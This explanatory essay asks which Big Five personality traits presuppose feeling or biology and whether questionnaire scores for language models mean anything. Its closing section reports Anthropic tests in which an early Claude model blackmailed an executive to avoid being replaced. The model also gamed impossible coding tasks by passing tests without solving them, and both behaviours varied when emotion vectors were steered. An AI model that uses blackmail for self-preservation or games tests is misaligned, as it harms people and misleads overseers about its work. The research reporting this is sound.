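# Which human personality dimensions depend on feeling, temperament or biology that language models lack

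## What a personality trait is, and three ways it can depend on feeling or biology

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to feel, think or act in a certain way that varies between people. Someone who snaps at a colleague one morning is in an irritable state, but if they do it most weeks for years, irritability is one of their traits. Psychologists usually measure traits by self-report, in which people rate how well short statements describe them. Researchers now give the same statements to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the scores as personality profiles. How to interpret such a profile depends on what the traits consist of. Worry and high spirits seem to involve feeling and bodily energy, while punctuality seems to be a matter of conduct, and a language model produces a kind of conduct without having a body.

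The most widely used set of human traits is the Big Five. It came from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few dimensions behind the correlations among many items. When people rate themselves or others on long lists of adjectives, the ratings tend to fall into the same five groups in many languages. Neuroticism is a proneness to unpleasant emotion; a neurotic traveller might lie awake before every flight. Extraversion covers sociability, drive and cheerfulness; an extravert at a wedding starts dancing early and pulls others in. Someone high in agreeableness takes in the neighbours' parcels and asks after their mother. A tenant high in conscientiousness pays the rent on the first of the month without reminders. A museum visitor high in openness might spend ten minutes in front of one painting.

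In *Between Facets and Domains* (2007), DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson found that each of these traits divides into two parts, which they called aspects. They took 75 narrow scales, fifteen for each trait, from two long questionnaires that 481 American adults had filled in, and ran a factor analysis on each set of fifteen. (For extraversion, a statistical test first indicated three parts, then two after they left out a scale for excitement seeking.) The two aspects of a trait correlate at between 0.51 and 0.64, but a person can be high on one and low on the other. From this work they built a 100-item questionnaire. The table gives two of its items for each aspect; agreeing with an item marked R lowers the score.

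| Trait | Aspect | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Volatility | "Get angry easily"; "Change my mood a lot" |
| | Withdrawal | "Worry about things"; "Am easily discouraged" |
| Extraversion | Enthusiasm | "Make friends easily"; "Laugh a lot" |
| | Assertiveness | "Take charge"; "Am the first to act" |
| Agreeableness | Compassion | "Feel others' emotions"; "Like to do things for others" |
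| | Politeness | "Respect authority"; "Insult people" (R) |
| Conscientiousness | Industriousness | "Finish what I start"; "Am easily distracted" (R) |
| | Orderliness | "Keep things tidy"; "Follow a schedule" |
| Openness | Intellect | "Like to solve complex problems"; "Think quickly" |
| | Openness (to experience) | "Believe in the importance of art"; "Get deeply immersed in music" |

The split matters because the two halves of a trait can differ in how much feeling they involve. DeYoung and colleagues describe compassion as emotional affiliation with others, and politeness as a more reasoned consideration of others' needs and wants. A system without feelings might conceivably be polite without being compassionate, and a single agreeableness score would average the two. The two aspects of extraversion also relate differently to politeness, since polite people tend to be slightly more enthusiastic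 than others and less assertive.

### Language models and the assistant character

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make one in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they repeatedly show the network the start of a document, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights to improve the prediction, using an enormous collection of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting such text well requires some grasp of character. In one of their examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, and David secretly wants the same job. To continue that story, a network has to take into account what each of them wants and believes.

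Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers supply conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights to bring the assistant's replies closer to what the developers prefer. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on hand-picked conversations, reinforcement learning (which makes replies more likely if a second model, trained on human feedback, scores them highly), and training against a written specification of the character. The result is a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many personas the network learned to simulate.

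Developers have considerable control over which character a model produces. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three freely available models to adopt eleven personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one. The persona can also change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally charged conversations, and questions that press a model about its own workings, moved the models they studied away from the default assistant. A personality test therefore measures, at best, the character a chatbot is producing at the time, since the same weights can produce others.

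A language model clearly lacks some of the sources of human personality. It has no body or hormones, had no childhood, and does not get tired or hungry. Marks and colleagues call its training "quite unlike biological evolution or human learning". Its own statements are a poor guide to what it lacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. The assistant picks up such phrases from people's writing about people, which is full of them.

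Affect, meaning feelings, moods and emotions, is harder to rule out, because the word covers several things. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found 171 patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts such as frustration and desperation. When the researchers manipulated these patterns, the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for internal states that affect behaviour as an emotion would, without claiming that the model feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* questions whether these states play the role that emotions play in living things. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a network can also represent the fear of a character in a story, or of the user. Evidence for an emotion of the model's own would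 therefore have to be a state that tracks what has happened to the system itself. A model certainly has knowledge about emotion, but whether it has functional emotions of its own is disputed, and there is no agreed test for felt emotion.

### What it means for a trait to presuppose feeling

The claim that a trait presupposes affect can mean three easily confused things. It can mean that the questionnaire items mention feelings. It can mean that an affective process is part of the trait by definition, so anyone who lacks the process lacks the trait. Or it can mean that, in humans, a biological system causes the differences that the questionnaire measures.

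For the description "worries a lot", the wording claim holds because worry is a feeling. Whether the definition claim holds depends on how one defines the trait. It holds if the trait is a proneness to anxious feeling. But a psychologist could also define the trait as a tendency to hold back and look for danger whenever an outcome is uncertain, and then the feeling accompanies the trait in people but isn't part of it. The cause claim holds, as far as anyone knows, because brain systems that defend against threat are involved and the differences among people are partly genetic.

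The item "is a reliable worker" mentions no feeling and describes only what a supervisor would see. The obvious definition, roughly keeping at a task until it is finished, doesn't need feeling either. But there is evidence of a biological cause here too. *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) cites two studies in which conscientiousness was associated with the volume of a region of the frontal cortex that keeps abstract goals active. "Make friends easily" differs from worry in that its wording describes conduct but its definition involves feeling. It counts towards enthusiasm, which DeYoung defines by how much a person enjoys reaching a goal.

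A trait can have a biological cause in humans without biology being part of its definition. All traits are heritable to some degree, reliability as much as anxiety, so if a biological cause were enough to make biology part of the definition, language models would lack every human trait. DeYoung counts intelligence as a personality trait, and its heritability in adults is about as high as that of the Big Five, yet a program that solves a reasoning problem has still solved it, even though it has no genes. The human cause is still a useful clue, because if a hormone or a brain system does a particular job in producing a trait, one can ask whether anything in a model does that job, and for some traits the answer may well be no.

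DeYoung similarly distinguishes between uses of the word "trait". He mainly uses it for a pattern of emotion, motivation, thought and behaviour. Some psychologists use it for the mental process behind that pattern, or for the neurobiology behind that process. He considers each step riskier than the one before because psychologists know less about it. He thinks it unwise to treat a person's questionnaire score as a validated measure of any particular underlying process, and we should be at least as cautious with a language model's score.

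### Traits as settings of a goal-directed system

DeYoung's theory shows what a definition without biology might look like. It starts from cybernetics, the study of systems that pursue goals and regulate themselves by feedback. *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle* counts human beings among these systems, of which a thermostat is a minimal example. DeYoung describes their work as a cycle: a goal becomes active, and the system selects an action, carries it out, interprets the outcome, and compares the new state with the goal. In people, most of these processes run in parallel, and mainly actions have to be done one at a time. Everyone has the mechanisms that run the cycle, but their settings vary from person to person. For example, some people are more strongly motivated by a chance of success, or more quickly alarmed by a setback. Traits are the patterns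 that result from stable differences in those settings.

| Trait | Function in DeYoung's theory | Functions of its two aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Exploring through action and engaging with particular rewards | Assertiveness: drive towards goals. Enthusiasm: enjoyment of a goal, attained or imagined |
| Neuroticism | Defensive response to uncertainty, threat and punishment | Volatility: active defence, to escape or remove a threat. Withdrawal: holding back from goals and plans in the face of uncertainty or error |
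| Openness | Exploring through thought and engaging with information | Intellect: finding logical and causal patterns in abstract material. Openness to experience: finding patterns in space and time in what the senses deliver |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting distant or abstract goals from disruption | Industriousness: putting distant goals first. Orderliness: keeping disorder away by following rules, one's own or other people's |
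| Agreeableness | Altruism and cooperation; fitting one's goals, plans and interpretations to those of others | Compassion: emotional attachment and concern. Politeness: restraint of aggressive or norm-breaking impulses |

DeYoung gives technical senses to several words in the table that sound like words for feelings. A reward is any stimulus that indicates progress towards a goal or its attainment. A punishment signals that a goal is definitely out of reach, and a threat signals that reaching it has become less likely. Uncertainty, which he also calls psychological entropy, grows with the number of plausible ways to read a situation and to act in it. None of these definitions requires nerve cells. He writes that biological constructs "are not necessary" for using the theory, although he thinks a complete account of personality should include them.

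A language model working as an agent, running commands and reading the results, goes through something recognisable as the cycle. Given a broken program to repair, it takes up the goal, picks a change, makes it, reads the test output and checks whether the tests now pass. We can then study withdrawal and industriousness in the functional sense, without referring to feeling, by asking how readily an error message makes the model abandon a sound plan and whether it is still on the original task after forty steps.

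Taken literally, though, DeYoung's definition of a trait excludes machines, because it covers only responses to kinds of stimuli that have been present in human cultures "over evolutionary time". This clause explains why the same traits appear in every culture. It also separates traits from what DeYoung calls characteristic adaptations, which are the goals, interpretations and strategies that belong to a particular life. Being a trial lawyer, for example, is an adaptation rather than a trait like being argumentative. Anyone applying the theory to models has to drop the clause and find another way to distinguish a model's lasting tendencies from a role that a prompt has just assigned to it.

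Some traits in DeYoung's theory still involve feeling. Enthusiasm involves enjoyment and compassion involves emotional attachment, and neither has an obvious definition that leaves feeling out. DeYoung holds that a system could run the basic cycle without agreeableness, and that people have it because they are social animals. The theory is a hypothesis even about people, and he describes its mechanisms as much less well established than the patterns they would explain.

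### The case that models have no traits of the human kind

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, a position paper for a workshop on human–agent collaboration, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) draw six characteristics of a trait from standard works on personality. A trait is an internal factor grounded in a person's cognitive and affective processes. It is stable over time and consistent across situations. Individuals differ on it, it influences and predicts behaviour, and it aptly summarises how a person behaves. The paper compares these characteristics with published studies in which models took Big Five tests, and concludes that models fully meet none of the six.

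Only the requirement of an internal factor mentions affect, and the evidence Zierahn and colleagues weigh on it concerns whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, whether they change with the format of the test, and whether a model can report on itself. The requirement of an apt summary involves bodies indirectly, through their objection that an item such as "I leave my belongings around" cannot apply to a model. That objection is to the wording, and better items could partly meet it. Stability, consistency, individual differences and influence on behaviour concern neither affect nor biology. A chess program that consistently favours sacrifices could meet all four. Intense feelings would not help a creature with no settled habits to meet the first two. The verdict therefore gives little support to the idea that models lack traits because they lack feelings.

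"Not fully met" does not mean refuted. Zierahn and colleagues find too little evidence to decide whether models meet the criterion of stability over time. The findings on behaviour are mixed. A personality that researchers induce by prompt does carry over into essays and risk-taking, but in other studies models' descriptions of themselves did not consistently predict their behaviour. Most models return the same flattering profile, high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which leaves few individual differences for a trait to describe.

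The case against models having traits is strongest on consistency across situations, because many studies found that changing the prompt shifts the scores substantially. DeYoung would not count every such shift against a trait. On his account, people vary around their own average during a day, and an experimenter can put introverts into an extraverted state. An introvert who has been lively for an hour later returns to their usual behavior, but it is less clear what a model would return to. The obvious candidate is the default assistant that Lu and colleagues studied. Zierahn and colleagues themselves allow that models may have stable characteristics of their own that would meet all six requirements, and suggest that one might be how strictly a model follows instructions.

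Judging whether a human trait can apply to a model is easier if we divide the trait into three parts: the events that trigger it, the process that follows, and the results that an observer or a questionnaire could record. We can then ask which of these a model has. Worry, for example, is triggered by a sign that something may go wrong. In a person, the process includes attention to danger, inhibition of action, bodily arousal and an unpleasant feeling. The results include delay, double-checking and the sentence "I'm worried". A model can take in the sign if it arrives as text or some other data, and it can produce all three results. It is harder to find out what process occurs in the model and to decide how much of the human process the trait requires.

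## What personality questionnaires ask about: feeling, behaviour or thought

Of the three claims about traits and feeling, the one about wording is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the items. In *What Do We Assess When We Assess a Big 5 Trait?*, Pytlik Zillig, Hemenover and Dienstbier (2002) checked it for 476 items from four questionnaires. The longest, the 240-item NEO-PI-R, appeared in the research literature far more often than any other. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short phrases, and the remaining two are lists of 100 and 92 adjectives.

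The three researchers rated every item themselves, splitting 100% between affect, behaviour and cognition. Behaviour meant actions others could observe, including passive ones such as watching television. Cognition meant thoughts, beliefs and ways of thinking. Affect included feelings and emotions, but also motives and preferences. For the item "is generally trusting", the average ratings were 37% affect, 12% behaviour and 52% cognition. "Generates a lot of enthusiasm" was rated half affect and half behaviour.

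| Trait | Affect | Behaviour | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 70% | Low (20% in the NEO-PI-R) | Low (12% in the NEO-PI-R) |
| Extraversion | 38% | 53% | About 9% |
| Conscientiousness | About 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Agreeableness | Differs between questionnaires; lower in the NEO-PI-R than in the adjective lists | Similar to extraversion | Second to openness |
| Openness | 35% in the NEO questionnaires, less in the others | Low | The largest component in all four |

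The two figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the other two components. Six more experts and 27 students rated the NEO-PI-R items and ranked the traits in much the same order. The three authors drew sharper contrasts between traits than these raters did, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Questionnaires for the same trait also differ in how much of their content is about feeling. The full NEO-PI-R neuroticism scale is 68% affect, while its short form is 93%. Most of the difference comes from the long version's impulsiveness items, which account for nearly all of its behavioural content. For extraversion, the NEO questionnaires include scales for warmth and cheerfulness, while the adjective lists put more weight on dominance. Two language models that took different extraversion tests may therefore have answered questions about rather different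 things.

The raters could also assign part of an item to a "bodily" category, but they used it so rarely that the researchers dropped it from the analysis. Big Five items seldom mention bodily sensations such as a racing heart or a tight stomach, but many describe actions that require a body. For example, this scheme would count an item about cycling to work, which a language model can't do, as pure behaviour.

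The broad definition of affect makes the affect column harder to interpret for models. An assistant that reliably picks the same one of two tasks has a preference in a functional sense, whether or not it enjoys anything. Wilt and Revelle (2015), in *Affect, Behaviour, Cognition and Desire in the Big Five*, treated desire as a separate fourth component. In a scheme like theirs, an item about wanting to be in charge can count as desire instead of feeling. That could lower the affective share of extraversion, which has a lot to do with pursuing things. The affective share of neuroticism would probably change less, since most neuroticism items describe unpleasant moods rather than wants.

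### Taking the feelings out of a neuroticism scale

Suppose a researcher wants to test a system that may have no feelings, and simply deletes the items that mention them. The questionnaire by DeYoung and colleagues, which is in the public domain, has ten items for withdrawal, the anxious half of neuroticism. Seven of them are about feeling blue, depressed, worried, afraid, threatened, embarrassed or comfortable with oneself. Three remain:

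- "Am filled with doubts about things"
- "Am easily discouraged"
- "Become overwhelmed by events"

Even these are borderline, because discouragement is a feeling as well as a habit of giving up.

In people, the three items would probably still measure neuroticism, only less precisely. People who are full of doubts also tend to worry and feel low, so an item about one gives information about the others. Pytlik Zillig and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist John Johnson that items about thoughts and feelings were about as valid as items about behaviour. But that depends on a link between hesitating and feeling anxious that has been observed in humans. A language model might agree that it is full of doubts because its developers trained it to admit uncertainty. We couldn't infer from its answer whether it also has anything like fear.

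Whether the shortened scale still measures neuroticism in a model depends on how neuroticism is defined. The three remaining items fit DeYoung's functional definition of withdrawal, as holding back under uncertainty, quite well. But if neuroticism is a proneness to unpleasant feeling, the researcher has removed the items that measure it and kept only some that measure what usually accompanies it.

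The percentages don't settle which definition is right. Pytlik Zillig and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes how psychologists measure traits, not how they should. Conscientiousness could have an affective side, such as guilt about a missed deadline, that the questionnaires don't measure. The researchers mention this gap, along with the small share of cognition in neuroticism and extraversion, and say psychologists may need more balanced questionnaires. The 6% for conscientiousness is therefore weak evidence that people can be reliable without feeling.

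They also suggest that acquaintances may be better judges of a person's conscientiousness, since they can see the behaviour, while people may better judge their own neuroticism and openness. This makes neuroticism especially hard to assess in language models. Observers can check whether a model finishes its tasks, but the usual way to learn about a hidden feeling is to ask, and a model's statements about itself are unreliable.

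### Items that don't fit a model

A test has content validity if its items together cover what it is meant to measure and are relevant to measuring it in the people or systems tested. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires for language models. The original items, written for humans, did not reach a sufficient level, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best of the five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families.

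Questionnaire items about behaviour can fit language models as badly as items about feelings. "I leave my belongings around", which Zierahn and colleagues criticised in their earlier paper, belongs to conscientiousness, the trait whose questionnaires contain the least affect. "I like to go to parties" fits no better. An item about enjoying difficult problems at least refers to something a model does, even if the enjoyment is doubtful. An item can fail because it mentions a feeling or because it assumes a body and a daily life, and rewording works much better for the second problem. For example, a researcher could ask a coding agent whether it leaves temporary files in a user's folders, but there is no similarly easy substitute for "often feel blue".

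Human scores on an original item don't directly show how people would score on a reworded one. Someone who drops socks on the floor, for example, may keep their computer files well organized. To compare models with people, a researcher would have to give people the reworded items too, and check that both groups read them the same way.

Better items did not make the results look like human personality. Differences between the 244 models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so knowing which model produced a score would barely help you predict it. Four of the five traits also merged, with correlations of 0.92 or more, far higher than those between the two aspects of a single trait in people.

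Any four of the Big Five include neuroticism or extraversion, the two with the most items about feelings, and at least two of the other three. So a trait with many items about feelings gave nearly the same information about a model as traits with items mostly about conduct or thought. If neuroticism measured something affective in these systems, and conscientiousness something behavioural, one would expect their scores to be less closely related.

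Zierahn and colleagues also compared the same models before and after post-training, and the results suggested that post-training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. That might help explain the merging, because being calm, kind, organised and curious all make a good impression. A low neuroticism score could then come from the same shift as a high agreeableness score, so it would be risky to take it as a sign that the model is hard to upset.

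### When the answer does not depend on the question

Another possible problem is that some respondents lean towards one end of the answer scale whatever the item says. Psychologists guard against this by mixing forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the score, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

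Suppose answers run from 1 to 5. An anxious person might give the first item a 4 and the second a 2. A model that tends to choose high numbers might give both a 4. If the test contained only the first item, the person and the model would get the same neuroticism score.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a formula:

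answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and b is the response bias, which is positive for someone who tends to give high answers. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Without noise, a respondent's average answer is θ + b on the forward items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse items. A higher trait level therefore raises the forward average and lowers the reverse average, while a higher bias raises both.

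That makes it possible to separate the trait from the bias. The trait score is the midpoint plus half the difference between the averages, and the bias is half their sum minus the midpoint. The anxious person, with averages of 4 and 2, has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. The model, with averages of 4 and 4, has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. Any respondent who ignores the content of the questions will also get a trait score of 3, the midpoint. A middling neuroticism score can therefore come from a moderately anxious character or from a system whose answers have nothing to do with worry.

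The same reasoning applies to a group. If its members differ mainly in the trait, those who average high on the forward items will average low on the reverse items, so the two averages will correlate negatively. The correlation will be positive if the members differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models trained to follow instructions, presenting each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

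| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, people | Forward–reverse correlation, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Under the formula's assumptions, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the stable differences between respondents, where r is the correlation. For neuroticism, this is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, it is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. The model percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 84% of a given model's answer is bias.

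The amount of feeling in the items explains little of the pattern. Neuroticism questionnaires are mostly about feelings and conscientiousness questionnaires hardly mention them, yet their correlations in models are almost the same. If the problem were that models lack the feelings they are asked about, conscientiousness should have done much better. These results give about equally good reason to distrust models' scores on both traits, but little evidence about which traits a model could have.

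The cause of the bias is unknown, but Meyer and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Five models gave the same number for every item, and excluding them lowered the correlations but left them clearly positive. Language models sometimes mishandle negation, which is common in reverse-keyed items, but leaving out the negated reverse-keyed items changed very little. The bias also doesn't look like a tendency to please by agreeing, because some models lean towards low answers and others towards high ones.

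The finding applies most strongly to the 46 of the 56 models that are openly available, which had between one billion and 70 billion weights. Among these, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant. The other ten were commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Their average bias across the personality and risk tests was about half that of the open models, but still more than twice that of the average person. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, their bias was no greater than that of the median person. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about differences between them. All ten date from spring 2026 or earlier, and more capable models may well be less biased.

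Behavioural tests of a trait need balanced keying just as questionnaires about feelings do. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will look adventurous. Meyer and colleagues tested models with 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of which were choices between gambles. With few or no reverse-keyed items, the measures seemed highly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to a test's items rise and fall together, was between 0.85 and 0.96 for the models. When the keying was balanced, consistency fell to around zero for both the gambles and the questionnaires.

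### Reliable scores from characters in a prompt

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García et al., 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion, that personality scores were reliable and valid for some models under some prompts. The researchers gave a model many versions of the prompt, each with a short description of a different person, and treated each version as a separate respondent. If the prompt describes somebody who dreads every exam, a capable model will mark "agree" for items about worrying and "disagree" for items about staying calm.

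This result is compatible with the study of 56 models, because Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters played by one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state. Meyer and colleagues list their focus on the default state among the limits of their study, and say it is unclear what should count as an individual when the respondent is a model. A model's answers can differ clearly between a nervous character and a calm one, even if its default score mostly reflects a tendency to choose high numbers.

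A model's questionnaire scores can be reliable and still predict little of its behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), persona prompts produced Big Five scores with an average alpha of 0.79 to 0.86 across models, which matches human levels. But the scores correlated only about 0.06 to 0.07 with the models' behaviour, explaining less than half a percent of the variance. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the Big Five and the tasks, since the answers were consistent. Serapio-García and colleagues, however, found that an induced personality carried over into text the model wrote afterwards. The two findings may be compatible, because writing in character is more like filling in a questionnaire in character than many tasks are.

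Neither result is evidence that the model has feelings. If a model scores high on neuroticism after being given a description of its character as anxious, it has used that description and what it learned in training about how anxious people answer, as a novelist could without feeling anxious.

A default model may still have a recognisable profile. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models psychological questionnaires repeatedly and in several languages, and found that their answers contained stable information about which model had produced them. Models were harder to tell apart across languages than within one. The paper reports that model identity explained substantial variation, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found. The studies used different tests and sets of models, and either difference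 could explain some of the gap.

A stable profile doesn't necessarily describe character, because Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too, at least within a questionnaire. A model that always leans towards high answers, for example, is easy to recognise by that habit alone. To check whether a stable profile reflects more than response bias, a researcher could compute it separately from the forward items and the reverse items. If the model scores as anxious on one set and calm on the other, the profile is little evidence of how it responds to threat.

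## Neuroticism: sensitivity to threat and negative emotion

Neuroticism questionnaires are mostly about unpleasant feelings, but the best-known biological theory of the trait starts from how animals respond to danger. In *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety* (2000), Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton attributed fear and anxiety to different brain systems. In their account, a rat that sees a cat feels fear. It wants only to get away, and it runs, freezes or, if cornered, fights. A hungry rat that smells cat near its food feels anxiety, and it hesitates because it wants both to approach and to leave.

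The fight–flight–freeze system deals with plain danger. The behavioural inhibition system takes over when an animal has a reason to approach something that may be dangerous. It detects that two goals call for incompatible actions and blocks both. The animal becomes more aroused and starts to investigate. A rat, for example, stretches towards food, sniffs and draws back. Meanwhile the system gives more weight to bad outcomes, until the rat either eats or leaves. Much of the evidence comes from drug studies. Medicines that relieve anxiety in people make rats less hesitant in such conflicts, but do much less to stop them fleeing from a threat they can see.

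An employee who wants a pay rise but dreads a refusal goes through a similar sequence. She writes the email but doesn't send it, rereads her manager's last message for signs of irritation, and lies awake imagining the reply. On this theory, neurotic people's defensive systems react to weaker signs of danger than other people's do, or react more strongly to the same signs.

DeYoung links volatility, the angry and changeable aspect of neuroticism, to the fight–flight–freeze system, as when a driver screams at someone who cuts in. He links withdrawal, the anxious and easily discouraged aspect, to the behavioural inhibition system, as when a patient leaves a letter from the hospital unopened for a week.

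Parts of this process don't require a body. A coding agent that must repair a customer database quickly without losing any records has goals that can conflict. If it stops, makes a backup and asks the user before continuing, it has inhibited an action and assessed a risk. Bodily arousal, such as a faster heartbeat and tensed muscles, has no obvious equivalent in software. In people, the anxious feeling keeps attention on the danger, and it is harder to say whether anything in a model does the same.

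### Baseline, reaction and recovery

Two equally neurotic people may be distressed in different ways. One explodes over a parking ticket and has forgotten it by lunch, while the other is only mildly annoyed but still thinking about it at bedtime. Researchers who study emotional inertia, the tendency of a mood to persist, ask people several times a day how they feel and estimate how far each answer depends on the one before. A simple version of the idea is this equation:

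x(t) = m + p(x(t − 1) − m) + b s(t)

Here x(t) is a person's distress at time t, and m is the baseline it returns to when nothing is happening. An event at time t has severity s(t), and b is the size of the person's reaction to an event of severity 1. The carry-over p, between 0 and 1, is the share of distress above the baseline that remains one step later, so a low p means a quick recovery.

Suppose Dana and Lewis both have a baseline of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and get the same rude email, of severity 1, at nine o'clock. Dana reacts strongly and recovers quickly (b = 4, p = 0.3), while Lewis reacts half as strongly but recovers slowly (b = 2, p = 0.8).

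| Time | Dana's distress | Lewis's distress |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9:00 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10:00 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 11:00 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 12:00 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The total extra distress over all the hours that follow is b/(1 − p), which is 5.7 for Dana and 10 for Lewis. If emails half as rude arrived every hour, Dana's distress would settle at about 4.9 and Lewis's at 7. Lewis might therefore score higher on a neuroticism questionnaire about how often people feel upset, although anyone who watched them open the first email would have thought Dana was more neurotic.

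Kuppens, Allen and Sheeber (2010), in *Emotional Inertia and Psychological Maladjustment*, found that emotions carried over more from one moment to the next in people with low self-esteem and in people with depression. In a 1991 diary study, Niall Bolger and Elizabeth Schilling found that neurotic people reported more stressful days and also reacted more strongly to them. The stronger reactions explained about twice as much of their extra distress as the greater number of stressful days did. The events s(t) therefore depend partly on the person, since someone who is quick to argue gets into more arguments.

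### What remains when a conversation is cleared

In a conversation with a language model, t counts turns instead of hours. The model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, and everything specific to the conversation is in the context, the text the model takes as input. The current level x(t), if a model has one, depends on that text, so it is lost when the user opens a new conversation.

The quantities m, p and b can persist across conversations, because they describe how the model tends to respond and come mainly from the weights. A model that reacts badly to criticism in a thousand conversations has a large b, even if it remembers none of them. Amnesia in people is a partial parallel, because someone who can't remember this morning's argument can still have a short temper. A prompt that assigns the model an anxious character can change all three quantities for as long as it stays in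 the context, so a trait measurement has to hold the prompt constant or average over many prompts.

Lewis calms down overnight without doing anything, as his body settles and his attention moves elsewhere. A model doesn't change between messages, so even if the user returns after a week, its last distressed reply is still there to influence the next one. This carry-over may be mostly a tendency to continue in the tone of the existing text. Deleting the distressed turns would reset it at once.

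Many assistants can now save notes and retrieve them in later conversations, which gives them some continuity. *Functional Emotion Without Character* distinguishes this from having a personal history. It proposes testing whether a past event changes how the system evaluates things afterwards, or whether the retrieved note only adds words to the context. A child bitten by a dog may flinch at dogs for years without remembering the bite. If a model's only record of an event is a note and that note is deleted, the model would respond as if the event had never happened.

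### Emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To measure x(t) in a model, a researcher needs something better than the model's own description of its mood. The 171 emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a candidate. They come from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The method uses activations, the numbers that a network computes at each of its successive layers as it processes text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow:

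1. Claude wrote twelve short stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotion words, or 205,200 in all. In each, a character experiences the emotion.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged these from the fiftieth token (a word or part of a word) onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
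3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. The difference is the emotion's vector, a long list of numbers that marks a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. They removed from each vector the main ways in which activations vary during emotionally neutral dialogues, since those have nothing to do with emotion.

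The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentions having taken Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the stated dose varies. As the dose approaches a lethal level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model replies, and the "calm" vector becomes less active. This is the detection step of the threat process, though the danger is to the user.

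Correlations of this kind don't establish that a vector affects behaviour, so the researchers also steered the model by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations as it ran. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* reports a rate of 72% when the researchers steered towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% when they did the opposite. The released version rarely uses blackmail in these tests.

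Cheating on programming tasks followed the same pattern. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The "desperate" vector was weakly active during the model's first honest attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked as the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, then fell once the tests had passed. This looks like an x(t) with repeated events and a recovery. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

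Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but stronger steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. This may be comparable to the volatility aspect of neuroticism. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as though the model had lost some of its hesitation. Gray and McNaughton's theory predicts a similar effect from anti-anxiety drugs, which make animals more willing to do what they had held back from. A single result in one early model only weakly supports such a close parallel, but it is the most direct evidence of withdrawal in the functional sense.

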